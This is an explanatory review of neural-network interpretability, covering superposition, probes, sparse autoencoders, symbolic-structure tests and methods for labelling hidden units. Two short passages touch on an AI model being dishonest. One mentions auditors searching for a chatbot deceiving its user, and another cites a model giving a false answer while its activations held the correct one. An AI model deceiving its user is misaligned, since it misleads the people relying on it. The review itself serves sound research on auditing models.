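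Those steps start from facts that the language model supplied. Suppose somebody writes "I can't say I disliked *Titanic*" and the model turns this into "dislikes(user, titanic)". Every proof that s(CASP) then produces may be valid, but the chatbot will still avoid a film that the person enjoyed. A reader can compare the sentence with the fact, which is much easier than tracing the mistake through a network's weights. Checking gets harder when the model writes rules too. In another example from the same chatbot, a language model links *Titanic* to a Batman film because a hero sacrifices himself in both. Adding knowledge this way is fast, but somebody has to check each addition.

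### Graphs whose nodes carry vectors

Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a compromise in 2021. His "quasilinguistic neural representations" are graphs of linked nodes, each carrying a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned. The graph connects vectors much as a sentence connects words, but a vector can record distinctions that words can't, such as the exact difference between two similar faces. An AI system would keep most of its detailed knowledge in a large store of these graphs and look up entries by similarity, so it wouldn't have to hold every fact in its weights.

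Training would produce the graphs, so nobody would have to enter them by hand. People could find the entry for a topic and replace it, and every system that relied on the store would use the new version. Drexler expected the meaning of the entries to remain partly hidden. In the worst case he considered plausible, a reader could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but could understand little of what it contained about them.

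Such a graph is only partly explicit, because its links may be readable but its vectors, like the activations of a hidden layer, are hard to interpret.

### A world model made by compression

In *Research Agenda* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis wants a program that takes in a large body of data and outputs a fully readable world model. This model, a description of how the world works that one can use to make predictions, would be written entirely in symbols. He hopes that it could contain enough new science to help make advanced AI safe. Understanding it would be hard but possible, like learning a vast piece of software and a new physics textbook together.

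Ruthenis's method is compression. The shortest full description of some data has to state each pattern once and reuse it. He argues that such a description would form a hierarchy, with general concepts at the top and details below. To keep it readable, he would measure its length in a language people already understand, such as Python. The description could include new terms, but they would have to be defined in Python, and every definition would add to the length. A neural network would be a very long definition because each of its weights would count separately, so he expects chains of short definitions that a person could follow one step at a time.

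Brevity and clarity can conflict, however. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest program for a task, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and hopes that practical adjustments will limit it.

It is also unclear how to find such a description. No general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so the plan needs a very good approximation. A commenter who works on program induction, the search for programs that fit data, objected that this would require a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it, and saw no clear advantage over existing work, including Cyc. Ruthenis answered that he would use different tools. He says the theory of learning an abstraction from suitable data is well developed, but he has only preliminary ideas for how a program could assemble that data by itself.

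### Does predictive power require complexity?

The strongest objection to readable world models draws on a theorem from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity *K* of a sequence or predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

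Any predictor *p* fails on some sequence. We can build such a sequence by running *p*, writing down the opposite of its prediction, and repeating. For instance, if *p* always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the result is 101010…, and *p* is wrong every time. The program that produces this sequence consists of *p* and a short instruction to reverse each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*.

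Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The sequence that defeats it must then be more complex than *n*. But that sequence is hardly more complex than *p*, so *p* must have a complexity of about *n* or more:

$$K(p) > n - c$$

Here *c* is a constant that depends on neither *n* nor *p*. The result holds even with unlimited computing time and data. Applied to world models, it suggests that any model short enough for a person to read in full will fail to learn some fairly simple patterns.

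The theorem applies to neural networks as much as to written rules, so it gives no reason to think that a readable model must be weaker than an opaque one of the same complexity. It is also about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, whereas a world model only has to handle the patterns that occur in the world. Legg shows that a trivial predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always predicts 0 is right about every digit after the first million.

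The theorem also concerns length, not organisation. An encyclopaedia is too long to hold in mind, but a reader can look up one article and understand it. Ruthenis argues that human knowledge has this form. People understand the body through organs, organs through tissues and tissues through cells, and they need only a few ideas at each step. If the world can be divided this way, a large model could be readable in parts.

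SNOMED CT gives this some support, since six of its statements were enough to explain the mistake about finger amputations. With default rules, though, a reader can't safely ignore the rest of a system unless something like Cyc's contexts or s(CASP)'s proofs shows it to be irrelevant.

MYCIN's doctors are evidence on the other side, because they followed good rules they could not justify. People also recognise faces and speak grammatically without being able to state how. Written human knowledge is readable partly because people could pass on only what they could explain, so it may be a poor guide to what an accurate model of the world would look like. Ruthenis concedes that parts of human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition, but he thinks an external model that people understood equally well would be good enough.

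Short definitions can still add up to a lot of reading. If each term depends on three others and the chain is ten levels deep, a reader with no background may have to learn 3^10, or 59,049, terms at the bottom level alone. If the definitions share most of their terms, the number could be a few dozen. It is an empirical question which case is closer to the truth.

Researchers could test this by training a neural network and building readable models of the same field from the same data, with a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million definitions. For each size, they would measure how much less accurate the readable model is than the network, and how many definitions a person has to read to predict the readable model's answer to a new question. If the accuracy gap closes while the amount of reading stays about the same, the defenders of readable models are right. If the gap stays open, or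 closes only when people have to read a growing share of the model, the objection holds in practice even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

Chess offers a small version of the accuracy test. The program Stockfish long judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned over many years. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, which made the program considerably stronger, and in 2023 they removed the handwritten rules. The handwritten rules clearly did worse than the network, but Ruthenis's plan depends on rules that a program would have to discover, and nobody has yet built a program that can do this for a field the size of medicine.

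## Why the concepts a neural network learns are hard to read

A programmer could look up how Stockfish's handwritten rules scored a knight near the centre of the board. The neural network that replaced those rules may well also score central knights differently from others, but nobody can find this distinction by reading the network's weights.

The concepts a neural network learns are hard to read for three reasons. A concept may be spread over many units, so no single activation shows it. A unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a high activation doesn't show which of them is present. And a network may learn a distinction that people have no word for, so finding it is not enough to understand it.

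### More features than units

The first two problems can arise together even in a layer with only two units. Suppose the layer has to record whether a photograph contains feathers, water or snow. Researchers call such properties features. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but the network can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for feathers, (−0.5, 0.87) for water and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow.

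The activations for a photograph are the sum of the directions of the features in it. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products:

| In the photograph | Activations | Feathers | Water | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| feathers and water | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

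When only one feature is present, the other two read −0.5. A unit that replaces negative results with zero removes this interference, so all three readings are correct. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the photograph reads the same as one with none of the features.

This is superposition. All three features affect the first unit, and water and snow each involve both units, so neither activation means much alone.

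Superposition works well if features are rarely present together. If each one is in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 photographs out of 10,000, and superposition's average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.00015. A layer that gave two features a unit each and always output 0 for the third would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature were in half of the photographs, dropping the third would be better, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.56 for superposition.

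Networks learn such arrangements during training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units.

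Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition may also not be the only reason units respond to several concepts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument that training can produce such units by accident even when there are enough units for every feature, so a bigger layer would not necessarily be easier to read. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the idea that each feature has one direction a useful approximation at best.

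*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition. This is a problem for auditors, who often look for rare behavior, such as a chatbot deceiving its user.

### Distinctions without a name

Adding noise that people can't see to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier label it a gibbon, so the classifier must rely on something that people don't. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes research by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that such errors occur because networks pick up patterns that people don't use, such as fine textures typical of sweaters. These patterns reliably predict the right label in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones, at least for pure prediction.

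*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for such concepts. It also warns that familiar words can mislead, because what a network has learned about "sentiment" in a text may differ from what people mean by it. A new word would avoid that confusion, but people would still have to work out when it applies and what follows from it.

### What a probe can show

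A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. To build one for "bird", they run labelled photographs through the network, record one layer's activations, and adjust one weight per unit until the weighted sum separates the birds from everything else. The earlier example, which used the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a cutoff of 2 to separate a robin from a car, is a probe for a layer with two units.

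Because a probe combines units, it can find a concept that no single unit shows. But it needs labelled examples, so it can't search for a concept that nobody has named. The examples may also leave open which concept it has found. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a data set, so a direction that separates them from everything else might stand for "basketball" or for "orange".

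A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to wings, and the final layer computes its score for "bird" as 2 × feathers + 0 × wings. A probe for wings would be right every time, but changing the wings unit would never change the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that real activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists a result in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations when the model had given a false one.

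Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. The results often disagree with those of probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects influenced the network's count, although probes could read the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the same parts, but those activations no longer influenced the network's count. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant.

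Probes can also fail to show which layer matters most. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, a probe along one direction worked across the early layers, from 0 to 15. Changing the activations along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5, but the probe results did not single out that layer.

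*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) made a similar comparison for individual features in a language model. It ranked the features once by how heavily a probe weighted them and once by how much small changes to them shifted the model's output toward "True" or "False". Many of the features the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answer. A smaller group consistently affected both the probe and the model, which makes them better candidates for concepts the model uses.

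### Sparse autoencoders and absorbed features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It turns a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of numbers *f*, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

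Here σ typically replaces negative values with zero, and *â* is the reconstruction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents, so only a few latents should be active for any given input. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one feature, even if the network stores its features in superposition. In the example with feathers, water and snow, three latents could each represent one direction.

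The penalty on active latents causes a well-known defect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, illustrate it with the features "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". Call their directions *s* and *t*. The activations for "sun" contain *s*, and those for "short" contain *s* + *t*. An autoencoder can rebuild both words in two ways:

| | Latent 1 stands for | Latent 2 stands for | Active for "sun" | Active for "short" |
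|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | *s* | *t* | latent 1 | latents 1 and 2 |
| Absorbing | *s* | *s* + *t* | latent 1 | latent 2 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the absorbing one needs only one active latent for "short", so training favors it. The latent for "starts with S" then stays inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S, because the more specific latent has absorbed that case.

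Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with artificial data. An autoencoder with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. Switching off the specific latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if they had already removed the "starts with S" direction from it. The model was still using the general feature for "short", even though the latent that seemed to stand for that feature was inactive. They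 found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and changing the number of latents or the strength of the penalty did not get rid of it.

"Bird" and "penguin" can have the same problem, since every penguin is a bird. A latent for "bird" that didn't activate on penguins would work like the rule "bird(X), not penguin(X)", but nobody would have written the exception down, and it would be part of the autoencoder rather than the network. An auditor who saw the latent inactive on penguins could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat them as birds.

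Absorption can also be partial, with a general latent responding weakly while specific ones make up the difference. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, accounts for this. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses absorption to measure how far latents can be trusted.

It is also unclear whether autoencoders find a network's features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with key parts frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests, including tests of how interpretable the latents are.

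*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes further problems with sparse autoencoders. In one study, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. In another, probes built on a few latents did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations, even when labelled data were scarce or noisy. An autoencoder may still suggest a feature that nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to intervene on the network to confirm that it uses the feature.

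### Hidden symbolic structure

A list of the features in a sentence leaves out how they are arranged. If the activations for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activations. Language models can tell these sentences apart, so their activations must also record which word is in which position.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks do this with a hidden form of symbolic structure. They use a formula from cognitive science in which each element of a structure (a "filler") is paired with its position (a "role"). Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*. Multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r* gives a code for the pair, and the code for the whole structure is

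$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where ⊗ stands for that multiplication, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result.

For example, let the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and leave out *W* and *b*. If the role "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1), then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which is easy to read. If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, CA becomes (4, 2) and AC becomes (4, −2). The letters are harder to see, but half the sum of the two numbers still gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second.

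Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network's vectors have this form:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and a set of roles, such as each letter's position in a list.
2. A program adjusts the filler and role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They replace the network's vectors with the formula's output, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the answer is right.

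The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters. Roles based on a letter's position from both ends of the list gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Roles based only on position from the left did poorly, which shows that a scheme can fail the test. Having more roles doesn't guarantee success. Across the small networks, a scheme with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the 21-role scheme based on position from both ends.

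The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for every part of the input that varied, in all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the largest change in the model's accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

They also edited the model's own vectors by subtracting the code for one pair and adding the code for another. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the code for 3 with the code for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model then usually answered as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of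 edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. These edits are better evidence than a probe because they show that the model's answers depend on the structure.

The replacement test alone would not be enough, because DISCOVER also passed it on a network that McCoy and colleagues built with a separate random vector for each pair. In that network, "C in first place" had nothing in common with "C in second place". They therefore hid some pairs while fitting DISCOVER and checked whether it could predict the codes for those pairs. It could not do this for the random network. For GPT-OSS, it clearly beat guessing on five of the six tasks but not on arithmetic. In a preliminary check with two hidden pairs, it was right 43% of the time on arithmetic, when guessing would have given 50%.

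McCoy and colleagues list several other limits. People have to propose the roles, so the method can't discover a structure nobody has thought of. A set of roles may pass even if it makes distinctions the network doesn't. The formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them or what later layers do with them. And a short program could solve every task they studied perfectly, whereas much of ordinary language doesn't follow such neat rules.

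They conclude that networks are approximately symbolic. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang et al. also report symbol-like processing. Some parts of a language model turn words into abstract variables, others continue the pattern among the variables, and others turn the result back into words. The symbols may come partly from the training data, since people produce much of it with symbolic systems. McCoy and colleagues cite *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) for this possibility.

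### Freiesleben's standard of evidence

Before these results, Freiesleben complained that researchers claim to find human concepts in networks without testing the claim properly. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must disrupt what the network does with the concept.

He grants that networks probably learn some human concepts. For example, people can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if it had learned only quirks of its training data. But he finds the evidence for concepts in single units very weak. In an influential study that matched units in image classifiers with concepts, a unit could count as a match if the region where it was active overlapped by just 4% with the region people had marked for the concept. Even the best example shown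 reached only 30%. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, although one class lost 50%.

DISCOVER meets much of this standard. Its hypotheses can fail, and its edits test whether the structure affects the output. It also supports Freiesleben's doubts about single units, because each edit changes every number in a vector. But the fillers in these experiments are the words, numbers and symbols of the input, so the method can show that a model has recorded "penguin" as the subject of a sentence, not what the model has learned about penguins.

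To meet Freiesleben's conditions for "bird", researchers would have to specify in advance which pattern of activations stands for it, and check that the pattern occurs for penguins and ostriches as well as robins. They would then remove the pattern and check whether the network stops predicting that these animals hatched from eggs, while its predictions about cats stay the same.

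## Describing hidden units with explicit concepts and rules

To test whether a network uses the concept "bird", researchers first need a claim about where in the network that concept is. They can get one by taking a single hidden unit and searching for a description of what activates it. The description can be a word, a formula or part of a larger set of rules. A person can read any of these but can't tell from reading it whether it is true of the network.

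### From single labels to logical formulas

Network Dissection, the method whose 4% overlap threshold Freiesleben criticised, gives each unit one label. It was designed for image networks in which a unit computes the same weighted sum at every place in a photograph and so has a separate activation for each place. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images with the outlines of 1,197 named concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these places with the outlines of each concept. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

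$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

If a unit's marked area covers 100 pixels, the airplanes cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above the 4% threshold. When the two areas are equally large, a unit scoring at the threshold has less than 8% of its area on the concept.

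Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the automatic labels. In the highest layer they examined, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 units. For those units, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. For one unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines". Both fit the photographs, but only the human label implies that the unit would also respond to a photograph of window blinds.

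Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. They replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, which together contained the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer human concepts than the single units did. But a network could classify photographs equally well with the mixtures, so failing to find a unit for "bird" doesn't show that the network can't recognise birds.

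A single word is often not enough to describe what a unit responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". In a network that recognises scenes, Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05 for overlap with the unit's activations. The best formula of length ten scored 0.17 and listed baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit responded to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label. Across all units, the average score rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of length ten, so even the longer descriptions overlapped poorly with the activations.

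The formulas also helped to distinguish units that responded to a broad concept from those that responded to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Another 28 units had formulas that seemed to combine unrelated things but described a coherent concept. For example, the things in "cradle or bus or fire escape" all have vertical rails, a concept for which the image collection had no label.

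Another network in the study reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One unit made the answer "contradiction" more likely and was active mainly when the word "man" was in the first sentence but not in the second. Formulas like this expose shortcuts, since leaving out a word doesn't by itself create a contradiction. In this network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network was when the unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network, a better fit went with higher accuracy (0.31). A unit that is easy to describe may therefore be a sign of crude reasoning, which is useful for an auditor to find.

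Mu and Andreas could not try every formula, so their program kept the ten best at each length and extended only those. It would therefore miss a good combination if none of the parts scored well alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula. That removes one source of error, but the highest-scoring formula can still be a poor description.

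INVERT, a later method, replaces the overlap score with one that needs only a list of what is in each image, not outlines. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) pair each image that contains a concept with each image that doesn't, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the unit is more active for the image with the concept. If a unit's activations are 5 and 2 for two photographs of dogs and 3 and 1 for two photographs without dogs, the unit is more active for the dog in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. Chance would give a score of 0.5.

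Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of trained classifiers, whose meanings are known. For three networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, INVERT found the right label for 73% to 87% of the units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. For two networks that outline objects, the difference was small or zero. The correct labels for hidden units aren't known, so these figures don't show how often INVERT labels them correctly.

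The score also allows a significance test, which gives the probability of a difference this large if the unit were unrelated to the concept. Small overlap scores had left open whether a label was a coincidence. But the search keeps the best of many labels. INVERT had 1,473 to choose from in these experiments, before combining any, and a unit unrelated to all of them would still pass the usual 5% test for about 74. The test is therefore much more informative when researchers run it on images they did not use in the search.

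Broad labels also tend to fit less well than narrow ones. For one unit, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" scored 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. A broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars covered 1.6% but scored 0.82. The program can search for either kind, so a unit's label depends partly on how broad a description the researcher wants.

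### Concept induction, step by step

Concept induction searches for a label in an ontology, so it can use concepts that nobody wrote on the images. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial from Kansas State University, explain it with an image collection called ADE20K:

1. They took 7,557 photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and trained a network called ResNet50V2 to tell them apart. It classified 86.5% of the validation photographs correctly.
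2. They ran 1,370 test photographs through the network and recorded the activations of 64 units in a late layer.
3. For each unit they found the highest activation. Photographs that reached at least 80% of it formed the positive set, and those at or below 20% formed the negative set. If the highest activation was 10, for example, the positive photographs had at least 8 and the negative ones at most 2. They ignored the rest.
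4. A program called ECII searched for an expression in description logic that applied to all the positive photographs and none of the negative ones.
5. They tested the resulting label on new images.

ECII searches using a list of the objects in each photograph and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Suppose the positive photographs contain cars, trucks or motorcycles, and the negative ones contain bicycles or pedestrians. Cars, trucks and motorcycles are all classed as motor vehicles in the hierarchy, so ECII can propose "motor vehicle" even if no annotator used that term. It can also propose a combination such as "mountain ⊓ bush" for photographs that contain both.

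An expression *E* should follow logically from the knowledge base *K* for every positive photograph and for no negative one. The second condition treats missing information as absence, so if an annotator forgot to list a car, ECII counts the photograph as one without a motor vehicle.

A perfect expression often doesn't exist, so ECII ranks candidates by coverage, the share of photographs in the two sets that the expression sorts correctly. Coverage can be misleading when one set is much larger than the other. With 10 positive photographs and 490 negative ones, an expression that applies to none of them sorts 490 of 500 correctly and scores 0.98.

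### How well the labels held up

Dalal and colleagues report results for two other data sets. The first was SUN2012, another collection of scenes, for which they used a network called InceptionV3 and again analysed 64 units. For each label they downloaded up to 100 images from Google Images and used 80% of them to confirm it. A label passed if the unit was active for at least 80% of the images found with that label. They also give the share of non-target images that activated the unit. A selection shows how much the labels varied:

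| Label | Coverage | Active with the label | Active without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dishwasher | 0.94 | 96.2% | 24.6% | 71.6 |
| crosswalk | 0.98 | 81.3% | 23.4% | 57.8 |
| broccoli, cheese | 0.98 | 93.8% | 39.0% | 54.8 |
| fence | 0.96 | 98.8% | 77.9% | 20.9 |
| tree, streetlight | 1.00 | 18.8% | 38.4% | −19.6 |
| little bear, cabinet | 0.96 | 0% | 54.9% | −54.9 |

Of the 64 labels, 32 passed. Coverage was at least 0.88 for every unit, even the one that was never active for images of its supposed concept, so coverage barely helped predict which labels would pass.

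The tutorial defines a label's error margin as the difference in the last column, but leaves a proper analysis of these margins to future work. Calculated from the published rates, the margins of the 32 confirmed labels run from 14.7 points ("pole, handrail") to 71.6 ("dishwasher"). Of the 32 units, 18 were also active for more than half of the non-target images. (The tutorial gives two definitions of the non-target rate. One counts how often the labelled unit responds to other images, and the other counts how often *other* units respond to images of the label. The published rates make sense only under the first.)

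What counts as "active" is also somewhat uncertain. For SUN2012, a unit's median activation on non-target images is above zero exactly when the unit was active for more than half of them, which suggests that any activation above zero counted. If so, the test accepted weak activations, even though the labels came from each unit's strongest ones.

Dalal and colleagues used the remaining 20% of the images for a significance test, and 29 of the 32 labels passed. The exceptions were "plant", one of two "cars" labels and one of two "field" labels. On the same images, five of the 32 units were active for less than 80% of the target images. Requiring both significance and at least 80% activation, as they did for their second data set, would leave labels for 25 of the 64 units.

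That data set, AG News, consists of short news texts on four topics. The labels came from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each label, GPT-4 wrote 20 test sentences with the label and 20 without it. Of 53 units with usable labels, 31 passed on the first half of the sentences, 25 of those passed again on the second half, and 23 of those 25 passed the significance test. Each half had ten target sentences, so one sentence changes the result by ten percentage points.

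The choice of comparison sentences matters more. One unit had the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad". Its target sentences included one about a car bomb in Baghdad, and the comparison sentences included one about weather forecasting in Boston and one about a drug trial in Chicago. A unit that responded to any news of violence, or to any foreign news, would also pass this test. Testing the unit on sentences about a bombing in Colombia and a football match in Baghdad would distinguish these possibilities.

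### Why a confirmed label can still mislead

Suppose a unit is active for 90% of the images that contain a fence and 30% of those that don't. "Fence detector" sounds like a fair description. If fences are in 10% of all images, then out of 1,000 images 100 contain a fence and 900 don't. The unit is active for 90 of the first group and 270 of the second, 360 in total. Only 90 of those 360 contain a fence:

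$$P(\text{fence} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

So anyone who infers a fence from the unit being active will be wrong three times out of four. For that inference to be right 90% of the time, the unit would have to be active for only about 1% of the images without fences.

At the same rate of 10%, the real "dishwasher" unit would be right 30% of the time. The real "fence" unit would be right 12% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet its label easily passed the significance test (p = 0.0006). That test shows that activations tend to be higher for images with fences, which can be true even when there are many false alarms.

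A higher threshold for "active" would usually reduce the false alarms but miss more fences. The network does not use this threshold, because the next layer takes the unit's exact activation together with those of the other units. A unit that is unreliable alone may be useful in combination with others, which is a reason to look for rules that involve several units.

### Turning activations into rules with exceptions

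NeSyFOLD builds such rules with a later version of FOLD, the algorithm that learned that birds fly unless they are penguins. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, describe how it works. The system runs the training images through a trained network and summarises each unit's activations for an image as one number. It then turns the number into 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), using a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of that unit's values. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per unit, for example:

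| Photograph | Unit 12 | Unit 54 | Unit 3 | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | hospital ward |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | bathroom |

From this invented table, the learner could produce a default for bedrooms and an exception:

```
target(X, bedroom) :- u12(X), u54(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- u3(X).
```

These lines have a clear logical form, but a reader can't tell what "u12" stands for. NeSyFOLD therefore takes the images that activate each unit most strongly and compares the active regions with outlines of labelled objects, much as Network Dissection does. If the best matches are "bed", "pillow" and "sink", the rule becomes "a scene is a bedroom if it has a bed and a pillow, unless it has a sink". The labels don't affect the calculation, so if unit 12 actually responds to any large flat surface, the rule's answers stay the same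 but its English version is wrong.

Researchers judge such rules by accuracy (how often they give the correct answer), fidelity (how often they give the same answer as the network) and size. Accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. If the network and the rules are each right on 86% of images, they can still agree on as few as 72%, because they may make their mistakes on different images.

Researchers can keep the rules short by training the network so that only a few "elite" units respond strongly to each class. Sawant and Krejčí report that this often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. A large rule set may still be too long for a person to read after this reduction, since a 60% cut to 5,000 conditions leaves 2,000.

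Even rules with high fidelity may describe only what the network answers. Sawant and Krejčí caution that extracted rules often approximate the boundary between a network's answers without showing how it computes them. Rules used only to describe the network do not meet all three conditions for an explicit structure, because editing them changes nothing in the network. NeSyFOLD can also replace the network's final layers with the rules. The combined system then computes its answers from the rules, so deleting the exception for sinks changes its answers, although the rules' conditions still depend on what the remaining layers detect.

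NeSyViT extends this to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that spreads information more widely. It replaces the final layer with one trained to keep few units active and push their values towards 0 or 1. The rules therefore describe a network that researchers have altered to make it describable. One rule classifies a scene as a bathroom if there is no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule is so broad that it would classify a beach as a bathroom unless an earlier rule in the list had already classified it.

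### Rules that a program can prove

Prophecy, a tool by researchers at NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University, leaves out the human labels and tries to prove its rules. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, define a rule as a pattern σ of activations in some layer *l* that guarantees a property *P* of the output:

$$\forall x:\ \sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the network's output for input *x*, and *F*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations in layer *l*. A pattern might be "unit 2 is active and unit 0 is not", and the property might be "the network classifies the image as a 5".

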